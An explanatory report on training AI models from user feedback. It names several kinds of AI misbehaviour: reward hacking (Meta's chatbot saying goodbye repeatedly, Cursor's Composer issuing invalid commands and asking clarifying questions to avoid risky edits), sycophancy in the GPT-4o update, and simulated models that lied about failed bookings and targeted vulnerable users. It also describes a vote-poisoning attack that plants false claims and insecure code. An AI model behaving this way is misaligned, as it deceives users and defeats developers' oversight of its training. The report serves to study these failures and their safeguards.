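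## Why behaviour can mislead: haste, strategy and sabotage

Even after correcting for silence, a developer still has to interpret the signals that users do give. Counting an accepted suggestion or a copied answer as approval assumes that people choose, at least roughly, what serves them. They often do, but they also act in a hurry or on impulse, and some try to steer the system or damage it.

### Noisily rational choice

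Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put this assumption into a formula for robots that learn from people. They treat a person's behaviour as a choice from a set of options, in which better options are more likely but not certain:

P(choice) = exp(β × value of that choice) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

The number β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option. With two options and β = 1, the choice probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use.

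Suppose one answer is worth a point more than another. Careful readers with β = 3 choose the better answer 95% of the time, and hurried readers with β = 0.3 choose it 57% of the time. In 100 tosses, a fair coin lands heads at least 57 times about one time in ten, so 100 hurried comparisons may not show which answer is better.

A reward model that assumes β = 1 for everyone would put the two answers 3 points apart for the careful readers and 0.3 points apart for the hurried ones. This kind of haste weakens the signal without reversing it. It can still distort training if people read short answers carefully and skim long ones, because the reward model would then learn that quality matters less in long answers.

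To use the formula, the developer also has to know which options the person had. In a comparison, both options are on the screen, but in other cases the developer has to work them out. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot can infer that stopping was better than what it was about to do. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about the options can lead to a wrong conclusion about what the person values.

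### Haste and convenience

A programmer can accept a code suggestion, fix it, or write the code from scratch, and these options take different amounts of work. Commenting on Cursor's training on user reactions, an anonymous user of the discussion site Hacker News wrote that some people accept code because "editing the suggestion was more work than accepting it".

Suppose a programmer's own code would be worth 5 points but take 3 points of effort to write, for a net value of 2. A slightly faulty suggestion is worth 3 points and takes no effort. At β = 1, the programmer accepts the suggestion 73% of the time. A model developer who ignores effort would conclude that the suggestion is 1 point better than the programmer's own code, when it is actually 2 points worse.

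More careful users would not solve this problem. At β = 3 the programmer accepts 95% of the time, because accepting is the better choice given the effort of fixing the code. The model then learns to write code just good enough not to be worth fixing.

Another commenter in the same discussion proposed tracking the code for longer, to see whether it survives review and still runs two months later. Tencent's Echo system does a short version of this by waiting until the programmer moves on. Longer tracking would give a better label, but the label would arrive too late for a training cycle of a few hours. The commenter expected companies to object to training on their code.

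Forced comparisons have a similar problem. If a chat window makes users pick one of two answers before they can continue, someone in a hurry may click either one just to move on. Hidden checks can estimate how common this is. But a hurried person may also pick whichever answer is quicker to scan, which looks like a preference for short answers. Randomizing the answers' positions doesn't remove that bias.

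### Impulse and later judgement

People can also regret choices they made without hurrying. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest would rather somebody moved the bowl.

Their model describes a person scrolling through a feed as two decision-makers, one impulsive and one thoughtful. After each item, the thoughtful one wants to continue with probability q. While that lasts, each item is worth v on average and costs W, the value of whatever the person could be doing instead. Once the thoughtful one has had enough, further items cost W and give nothing in return. But each item has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive one, who moves straight on to the next without considering whether to leave.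 Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. This gives:

expected items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the person stays away altogether. The table uses v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
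| Holds interest for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| Very moreish | 0.90 | 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Two kinds of content in the table lead to visits of 20 items, but one gives the user a benefit of 20 and the other gives none. A platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell them apart. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only p varies, the value that produces the longest visits always leaves the user with no benefit. A platform that kept raising p would see visits get steadily longer until the user suddenly quit.

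Moreish content isn't always bad, since it may also be more enjoyable. In another of their examples, v rises with p, and longer visits go with greater benefit up to a point. The model also assumes that the thoughtful side's preferences are the person's real ones, which is a value judgement that behaviour can't confirm. The model describes feeds, where the next item appears automatically. Chatbot users must type another message, so impulse may matter less, but a developer who rewards long conversations makes the same inference as the platform.

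One remedy is to ask people again later. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE to do this, and eight people used it for two weeks. It works as follows:

1. When someone uses ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, a language model checks whether the conversation belongs to one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework.
2. If it does, a pop-up asks the person to rate the answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as relevance, accuracy and trust. The person can ignore it.
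3. The extension then looks for an email on the same topic that shares many words with the conversation, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about a trip.
4. When the person opens such an email, a second pop-up shows the original exchange and asks for new ratings.
5. The extension also asks permission to share the relevant browsing history between the conversation and the email. Until the person agrees, that history stays in their browser, and they can refuse each request separately.

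The extension captured 182 conversations. Participants rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart. The table shows how the ratings changed, with the p-values that Gebreegziabher and colleagues report.

| Quality | Ratings that changed | Up | Down | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
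| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

Most answers that people reconsidered looked worse the second time. Only the fall in trust was statistically significant, and it would not remain so after a standard correction for testing five qualities. All 29 changes in clarity were downward, which would have given a tiny p-value if the test had counted each conversation separately. The test therefore probably compared averages for the eight participants, which is too few to establish much.

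The study also had no comparison group, so the second ratings might have been lower even if nothing had happened in between. One participant said the repeated questions had made them more critical of the chatbot's flattery. A matching email doesn't prove that the person acted on the answer. Homework accounted for 69% of the captured conversations.

The interviews show more clearly what immediate feedback can miss. One participant, fully confident in ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy, emailed it to colleagues, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. A thumbs-up at the time would have labelled that answer as good. Another participant discussed a school project with a chatbot, then read several papers and raised their ratings for relevance and accuracy.

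Most participants were comfortable with how BITE asked for consent, but three wanted finer control, such as approving individual web addresses. BITE did not train a model on the ratings, so it remains untested whether later judgements make better training data.

### Strategy

Some people choose their reactions to influence the system. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) uses a mathematical model to show why a user might avoid clicking on videos they enjoy. If the platform sorts people into overly crude types, clicking on an unusual favourite can lead to recommendations that suit the user less well overall.

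In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested for such behaviour with a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657. After a warm-up session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. They told a third group nothing about how the algorithm worked. The player chose songs at random for everyone, so differences between the groups could not come from better recommendations.

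Participants who had heard about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average in a five-minute session, compared with 6.4 for those who had heard about listening time. Some of them may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. That explains less well why the half of participants who expected personal recommendations at the end rated 3.6 more songs than those who thought the study was about the general public's taste. They also skipped more songs early, apparently to give the algorithm more to learn from.

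The instructions certainly changed how readily people reacted, but additional ratings are not necessarily false. Some participants did describe giving misleading labels. One hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a like anyway, hoping to hear more punk. Others said that on their own accounts they avoid liking some songs they enjoy, so that their feed doesn't fill up with similar ones.

About 47% of participants described such tactics on real platforms. This figure is rough because ChatGPT sorted the written answers, and its results over ten runs had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

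People also try to influence what others see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) surveyed 100 users, 32 of whom had interacted with content, or avoided it, to affect other people's feeds. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes research on TikTok users who followed accounts and shared videos partly to counter what they saw as the suppression of marginalised groups.

*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), by contrast, predicts that strategic behaviour will be fairly limited because most people won't make the effort. The evidence from real platforms can't settle this because it is largely self-reported. Cen and colleagues name field experiments as the next step.

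Chatbot users may have less reason to be strategic than music listeners. One person's reaction makes little difference to a general model, unless the chatbot also adapts to that person. But people sometimes change their behaviour even when they gain nothing from it. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, by Treiman, Ho and Kool, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Participants who believed their choices would train an AI rejected unfair offers more often than the others. The study had 213 participants, according to *TRIADS-funded group studies how AI changes human behavior*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU.

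Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, found the same shift across five experiments, whether or not participants could benefit from the AI's training. The shift continued even when participants returned for another session and were told that their choices would no longer train anything.

People who rejected unfair offers while training an AI may have been trying to teach it to be fair, but the researchers didn't ask about their motives. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool suggests that they "could just be taking the easy way out" by following a natural dislike of unfair offers. A later study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), supports this explanation. Its game paid participants the most if they accepted unfair offers, both immediately and in a follow-up session.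 People who knew they were training an AI still tended to reject those offers, which the researchers took as a sign of intuition rather than deliberation.

People who don't know that they are labelling have no reason to manipulate the results, but they also have no reason to take care. If they know, they may take more care or they may try to influence the results, and the ultimatum games suggest that knowing doesn't reliably make people think harder.

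Telling users nothing doesn't guarantee natural behaviour either. In the music study, people told nothing about the algorithm rated about three more songs than those told that it tracked listening time, presumably because they already believed that likes matter. A small change in what a company tells users could also change their behaviour enough to make data from before and after hard to compare.

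### Trolls and false votes

Other users want the system to learn the wrong thing. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) examined messages that people had sent to Meta's BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the messages poor, for example because they were off topic or made no sense. They rated 42% of the poor messages, or about 13% of the total, as rude or inappropriate. Not all of these came from people trying to do damage, but a developer would not want a chatbot to learn from them.

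To measure the harm, Ju and colleagues trained a classifier on 200 labelled examples, about 10 per user, to recognise unsafe messages. They took accurate labels and altered those of half the simulated users. They then tried several filters, all using models trained on part of the data to predict the labels in the rest. One filter removed every label that disagreed with the prediction. Another also removed everything from users whose labels disagreed too often, since trolls tend to mislabel repeatedly. The table shows the classifier's error rate, where guessing would give 50%.

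| What half of the users do | No filter | Filter by label | Filter by label and user | All troll data removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label honestly, like the rest | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Reverse most labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Label carelessly, often at random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Mark everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Send only subtly unsafe messages and mark them safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

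Looking at each user's whole record helped in most cases, but it caused slightly more errors when every user was honest. Both filters made results worse when users sent only subtly unsafe messages and marked them safe. One likely reason is that the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages for the models to learn from.

These filters would be harder to use on a chatbot's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Most users leave far fewer than ten ratings, which is too few to judge their reliability. Someone with unusual tastes may also disagree with the prediction as often as a troll does, so a filter that works well for toxic language could remove honest users with minority views from preference data.

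In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied a more targeted form of sabotage, asking whether one ordinary user with no access to the training system could change a model for everyone by voting on its answers. They mixed simulated malicious votes with ordinary preference data and trained small open models on the combined data.

On questions with two possible answers, the model's rate of choosing a false claim about an invented animal rose from 5% to as much as 65% when 200 of 2,000 training examples were malicious. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only overall performance would have missed the problem.

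Adding honest votes gave little protection. In a test with false financial news, the original model chose the false headline 34% of the time. After training with 100 malicious votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, it did so 73% of the time. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of malicious votes rather than their share. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because malicious votes all push in the same direction, while ordinary votes mostly concern other things and so don't cancel them out.

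The false claims were much harder to plant in answers to open questions, which are closer to how people use chatbots. When 5,000 of 10,000 examples were malicious, the claims appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure programming habits were easier to plant, appearing in 60% of answers to open coding tasks when 200 of 2,000 examples were malicious. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows than to teach it a new "fact".

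Hillel and colleagues did not test any defences, and commercial systems may have safeguards that their experiments lacked. Because the attack depends heavily on the number of votes, limiting how many each account can contribute to training should help, although an attacker could open more accounts. Filters that compare a user's votes with everyone else's would probably work poorly on votes about an invented animal, because nobody else has voted on it.

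### Machines as labellers

Some labels that look human come from software. Since programs can solve most picture CAPTCHAs, a labelling system may record a bot's answers as a person's judgement. An AI agent that uses a chatbot or code editor for somebody also rephrases requests and accepts suggestions, so the logs may record the agent's standards as the user's, even though neither meant to label anything.

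A fairly small share of such labels could change the result. Suppose 60% of people prefer the shorter of two answers, but agents always choose the longer one. If agents make one sixth of the choices, the two answers tie, and with any larger share the longer answer wins. The developer would then be training the model partly on another model's choices while believing that users made them.

Methods designed to catch careless people may not catch agents. An agent can read both answers in full, pass attention checks and behave consistently, so a filter might rate it as a reliable user. Agreement between agents is weak evidence that they are right, because language models often make the same mistakes, as they did in the ECHO data. Developers can exclude traffic from interfaces meant for programs, but an agent using a person's browser and account is much harder to distinguish from that person.

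## What models learn when trained on user reactions

Meta, OpenAI and Cursor are among the few companies that have described in detail what happened when they trained a model on user reactions in a live product. Each company's model learned something the company didn't want. A 2024 simulation covers worse outcomes, which researchers could hardly test on real people.

### Meta's Love reactions

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive and related to long-term satisfaction. They compared hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down by how well each reaction on a person's first day with Meta AI predicted whether that person would still be using it in the second week. When the share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.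 People who already like chatbots may both leave more hearts and stay longer, so these results don't show that satisfying answers made people stay.

They then trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get a heart. Each of the million training examples contained a chatbot message, up to ten earlier turns and a label showing whether the message got a heart. A random million messages would have included only about 1,000 hearts, so the researchers raised the share to 10%, or 100,000 examples. Given one message with a heart and one without, the reward model scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time.

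The reward model also predicted how users would react to whole chatbots. The researchers had ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts, then compared each version's average predicted score with the change in hearts when users tried it. The correlation was 0.95. However, Meta had not trained any of the ten directly to earn hearts, so the scores may be less reliable for a chatbot that has learned to raise them.

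In the main experiment, the heart model was one of three reward models. The other two scored helpfulness and safety, based on annotators' judgements. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four answers, and training moved it towards the one that scored best. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

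| Measure | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that got a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Harmless requests refused | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues report relative gains in hearts of 9.7% and 28%. In absolute terms, the larger gain is 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. The true interval is probably wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can leave many hearts.

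The reported losses of helpfulness, 4% and 16%, are hard to interpret because reward scores have no fixed zero. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a better idea of their size by converting score gaps into preference rates. With a gap of 0.25 points, an annotator would prefer the version without heart training about 56% of the time, and with a gap of 0.07 points, about 52%.

The chatbot's tone changed most. Its answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but stayed about the same length. Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at distinguishing accurate answers from inaccurate ones, so the researchers expected training with it to improve only tone and style.

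People often leave a heart to close a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. This is reward hacking, but it explains little of the 28% gain. If the extra goodbyes also earned hearts at twice the average rate, they would raise the total by only about 2%. Most of the gain probably came from the warmer tone.

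Hearts also conflicted with safety. Users rarely leave a heart on a refusal, so the reward model sometimes gave correct refusals low scores. Filtering the training data barely helped, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate, but unsafe answers still rose by more than a percentage point. They suggest that future work reward hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness.

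### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about a day.

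The update combined several changes, including new ways of using ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, fresher data and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably contributed, because users can favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and did not break down the effect by change, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem more generally to too much attention to short-term feedback.

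None of the tests that OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. Results generally looked good in the offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, and also looked good in the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. But OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-ups should do well on such a test whether it gives better answers or more flattering ones. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

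People often like sycophantic answers, so more ratings of the same kind would not have solved the problem. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a study in *Science* of 11 language models and 2,405 people. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. People preferred the sycophantic models, even though a single conversation with one reduced their willingness to apologise or repair a conflict by up to 28%. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* covers Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. In rare cases, conversations undermined users' judgement, and the users initially rated those conversations positively.

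Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how a modest preference for agreement can grow during training. In an idealised version of RLHF, the trained model's probabilities follow this rule:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(k × reward)

Here k measures how strongly training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the rest, and the reward model scores agreement one point higher. With k = 1, agreement rises to 40%, and with k = 2 it rises to 65%. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time at first, the figures would be about 3% and 7%. Training therefore increases agreement with false beliefs most on questions where the model already gave both kinds of answer fairly often.

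Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing answers to stop agreement from increasing. In this example, the penalty would be one point. Knowing when to apply it is difficult, because penalising all agreement also discourages the model from agreeing with users who are right.

OpenAI's own changes were mostly to its release process. It added tests for sycophancy and said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when the A/B results were good. It also planned a testing phase for volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates. It trained its next major model against sycophancy directly; the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward.

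On a fixed set of conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model. GPT-5 was to some extent trained for this test, so the measurements on live traffic are more convincing. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users, though OpenAI gave no absolute rates. OpenAI continues to train GPT-5's router, which chooses the model that answers each message, on passive labels such as users switching to a different model.

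Newer models can still be sycophantic. Anthropic's automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Anthropic used guidance training data for Claude Opus 4.7 and reports that the model's rate for relationships was half that of Opus 4.6, with improvements in other areas too.

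Tests by outsiders may miss some of what users experience. Klem and Peters (2026, *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*) gave the same prompts to four recent models through their consumer apps and through the programming interfaces that most researchers use. The apps were generally more likely to validate users, soften criticism or accept their view of a situation. DeepSeek's model was a large exception when shown both sides of the same conflict. It told both people that they were in the right in 82.3% of cases through the programming interface, but in 43% in the app. Klem and Peters also cite a study by Kirgis and colleagues that found less overt praise from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which fits OpenAI's figures.

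None of these results shows how much of the remaining sycophancy comes from training on user reactions. Sycophancy can also come from paid annotators who favour agreement, or from the text that models learn from before any feedback.

### Cursor's Composer

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, edits files and runs commands for a programmer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that Cursor trains Composer on users' reactions in the same kind of cycle as the Tab model. Each cycle takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens of interactions. Before releasing a new version, Cursor tests it on benchmarks to check that it hasn't become much worse at anything.

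In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or starting rates. If the 3.13% is a relative change, a starting rate of 10% dissatisfied messages would have fallen to about 9.7%. The new version was also 10.3% faster, which may have pleased users regardless of the quality of its code.

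Composer also learned two ways of avoiding bad rewards. In the first, it exploited how Cursor handled invalid tool commands. Composer uses tools by writing commands in a set format, such as a request to read a file, and Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid command. If a success scores 1 and a failure −1, a model with a 20% chance of completing a task has an expected reward of −0.6 for a real attempt, while an invalid command has no effect on the score. As training made failed attempts less likely, some of their probability could move to invalid commands. Composer began producing these on tasks where it was likely to fail, and Cursor fixed the problem by counting them as failures.

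The other problem was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the code it edited, so a risky edit could lower its score but a question could not. Without a correction, it would have made far fewer edits. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the editing rate. This fault was harder to correct because a question is often the right response to an unclear request.

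Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is easier to catch with real users. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas people trying to get work done notice when it stops helping. They therefore compare each hack to a "bug report" for the training system.

This argument has some merit, because a programmer waiting for an edit can notice that it is missing, and a benchmark has no such user. But according to the account of the clarifying questions, Cursor's monitoring exposed the problem, not users' complaints. Engineers had to see that the editing rate was falling and decide that this was bad. Jackson and colleagues add that raising the reward makes the model better if the reward captures what users want. That is true by definition, but a hack is a case where the reward fails to capture it.

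The argument also works better for code than for conversation. A programmer whose task is unfinished will probably complain or try again, but someone who receives undeserved praise may be delighted, as the first users of the GPT-4o update apparently were. Even in programming, an edit with a hidden security flaw counts as a success until someone finds the flaw.

### Models that exploit vulnerable users

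The most worrying results come from an older simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B, a small model, on ratings from users simulated by other language models in four settings. They repeatedly collected conversations, picked out the highest-rated and lowest-rated, and trained the model on them with KTO.

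| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Supporting a wish to do something harmful, such as take drugs | To encourage the user |
| Booking a ticket | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To lie about it or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | The user trying it and enjoying the short-term result | To leave out the risks |
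| Political questions | Strong agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The model had been through safety training and began with almost no harmful behaviour in most settings, but its behaviour changed within a few rounds. Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

In those runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users doing so. The background descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and give everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the descriptions did not call the vulnerable users gullible. Encouraging harmful behaviour in all users would have lost far more reward from the 98% than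 it gained from the 2%, so the model had to tell the two groups apart to increase its reward.

Average scores can hide such targeting. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve scores on the safety benchmarks, which could give a developer false confidence. The second was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model switched from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded to discouraging people from travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather. The filter was worse at detecting this subtler deception.

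The simulation shows that training can produce targeting, but not how often this would happen in a real product. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harm, and they describe the setup for advice on risky actions as unrealistic. They argue that the results still matter if even a small share of real users would reward harmful answers.

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model can't easily tell which users want validation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to comfort simulated users, using the users' emotional reactions as the reward. Between 0% and 50% of the users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault in half of them.

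Before training, the model cleared 34% of at-fault posters of blame. This share hardly changed when the training included no validation-seekers, and it rose by about 3 to 4 points for each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seekers. The model became more lenient with everybody, including innocent posters, but it could still tell the two groups apart as well as before. Adding a request for honesty to the post did not measurably reduce the rise in the share of at-fault posters cleared, which was 11 points with the request and 13 points without it.

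When the simulated users' goals were visible during training, the model behaved more like the one in the 2024 study. It cleared at least 96% of people who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others. This suggests that the information a chatbot has about its users affects who gets hurt. A chatbot with access to past conversations may have enough information to treat people differently, and OpenAI has said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

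Zhang and colleagues also used simulated users and mainly one small model. They tried penalising undeserved endorsement, but the results varied too much between training runs for them to recommend it. Like the earlier study, theirs found that common sycophancy benchmarks did not detect the change.

Newer commercial models can also exploit people's vulnerability, though the available test used instructions rather than training on feedback. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models a hidden sales goal, such as persuading an airline customer to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. Fourteen models pushed the goal, while GPT-6.1-sol did so in at most 2.1% of replies. Twelve used the customer's distress or shortage of money as an argument for the goal. Training that rewards sales or good ratings could therefore strengthen something most of these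 models already do when told to sell.

The results of Jiang and colleagues also matter for using AI models to filter out exploitative replies. Models without special training identified these replies with at most 62% accuracy on average, where guessing would give 50%. Classifiers trained for the task reached 79%, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability they had not been trained on.

### Which signals failed and which safeguards worked

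Hearts and thumbs failed as training signals because people can sincerely like an answer that is inaccurate or bad for them. Selection bias made this worse for Meta, since hearts cluster in emotional conversations and a model trained on them learns the tone that suits those conversations. In the booking simulation, the signal failed because users could not see that the booking had gone wrong. Composer's faults came from rules that ignored some outcomes, so Cursor could correct them by changing the rules. That correction isn't available when a user sincerely gives a heart and the software records it accurately.

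The table compares the safeguards whose effects researchers or companies measured.

| Safeguard | Measured effect | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Lower weight on hearts (Meta) | Helpfulness fell by 0.07 points instead of 0.25 | As many unsafe answers, and only a third of the gain in hearts |
| Reward for avoiding sycophancy (GPT-5) | 69–75% less sycophancy in live use | An unknown absolute rate |
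| Training on personal guidance (Claude Opus 4.7) | Half as much sycophancy about relationships | Some sycophancy, by Anthropic's own measure |
| Changed reward rules (Composer) | Editing rate stabilised | Any faults that monitoring doesn't track |
| AI filter on training data (simulation) | Fewer harmful answers, no more lies about bookings | Subtler steering |
| Safe examples in training data (simulation) | Little reduction in harm | Better benchmark scores that hid the problem |

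The largest measured improvements, for GPT-5 and Claude, came after the companies defined the unwanted behaviour and began measuring it separately from what users liked. Separate measurement helps only with faults that someone has thought to measure. OpenAI's testers sensed a problem with GPT-4o before release, but the company had no sycophancy score to set against the favourable user ratings. It has since promised to give testers' impressions more weight, but has published no figures on whether this catches more problems.

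## What users are told and how they agree

Companies that train chatbots on users' conversations and reactions usually do so by default, unless users opt out. Whether users have really agreed depends on what the company tells them, what happens if they do nothing, how much the opt-out covers, and whether they can take their data back later.

### What happens if users do nothing

Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Microsoft's Copilot chatbot (not GitHub Copilot) train on consumer conversations unless the user opts out. The table combines that report with the companies' own pages, where those pages address the subject.

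| Product | Training on personal accounts | How long the company keeps chats |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Claude | On unless declined; existing users had to choose in 2025 | 5 years with training on, 30 days with it off |
| Gemini | On for chats, off for audio and live video | 18 months unless changed, 3 years for chats that reviewers read, 72 hours with the setting off |
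| Copilot | On for conversations, off for voice | 18 months |
| Grok | On, including public posts on X | Engadget gives no period |
| Meta AI | On, with no opt-out in the US | Engadget gives no period |

Press accounts differ on whether Meta's users can opt out. Engadget reports that Americans cannot, while people in the UK and EU can object through a form. Scripps News describes a "Help improve our AI" switch in Muse, Meta's newer AI agent, and quotes Meta's promise not to use people's Muse interactions to develop its AI when the switch is off. Both accounts can be right if the switch covers only Muse, not the assistant inside Facebook and WhatsApp.

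The 18 months in the Copilot entry come from a Microsoft FAQ and may not apply to a newer version of the app, which has separate privacy information. Before it began training on consumer data, Microsoft wrote in *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* that it would leave out the European Economic Area "until further notice". That exclusion may have changed since.

The default setting decides whether chats are used for training for everyone who doesn't know the setting exists. Suppose 30% of users know about it, and half of those are happy to share their chats. If training is on by default, the 15% who know and object turn it off, so 85% of accounts supply data. If training is off by default, only the 15% who know and don't mind turn it on. In both cases, only 15% of users have knowingly agreed.

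When Anthropic changed its terms in 2025, it told existing Claude users that after 8 October they would have to choose a training setting to continue using Claude. This at least made them look at the question, but someone in a hurry may click whatever lets them get on with their work, as with forced comparisons between two answers.

According to *Data controls in ChatGPT*, OpenAI does not train on content from business, education and healthcare accounts, or on data sent through its API, unless the organisation chooses to share it. Anthropic's policy is similar. Paid personal subscriptions such as ChatGPT Plus are not business accounts, so training is on by default.

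### What the settings cover

The name of a setting is often the only notice a user reads. ChatGPT's is "Improve the model for everyone" and Claude's is "Help improve Claude". Jennifer King, a Stanford researcher who led a 2025 study of how AI developers collect data, told Kantrowitz (2026) in an interview for *Hey, You Should Probably Check Your Chatbot’s Privacy Settings* that such wording was "obscuring what they're really doing by appealing to your social good". The data does help to improve the models, but someone who reads "improve the model" might picture usage statistics rather than a stored conversation about their health.

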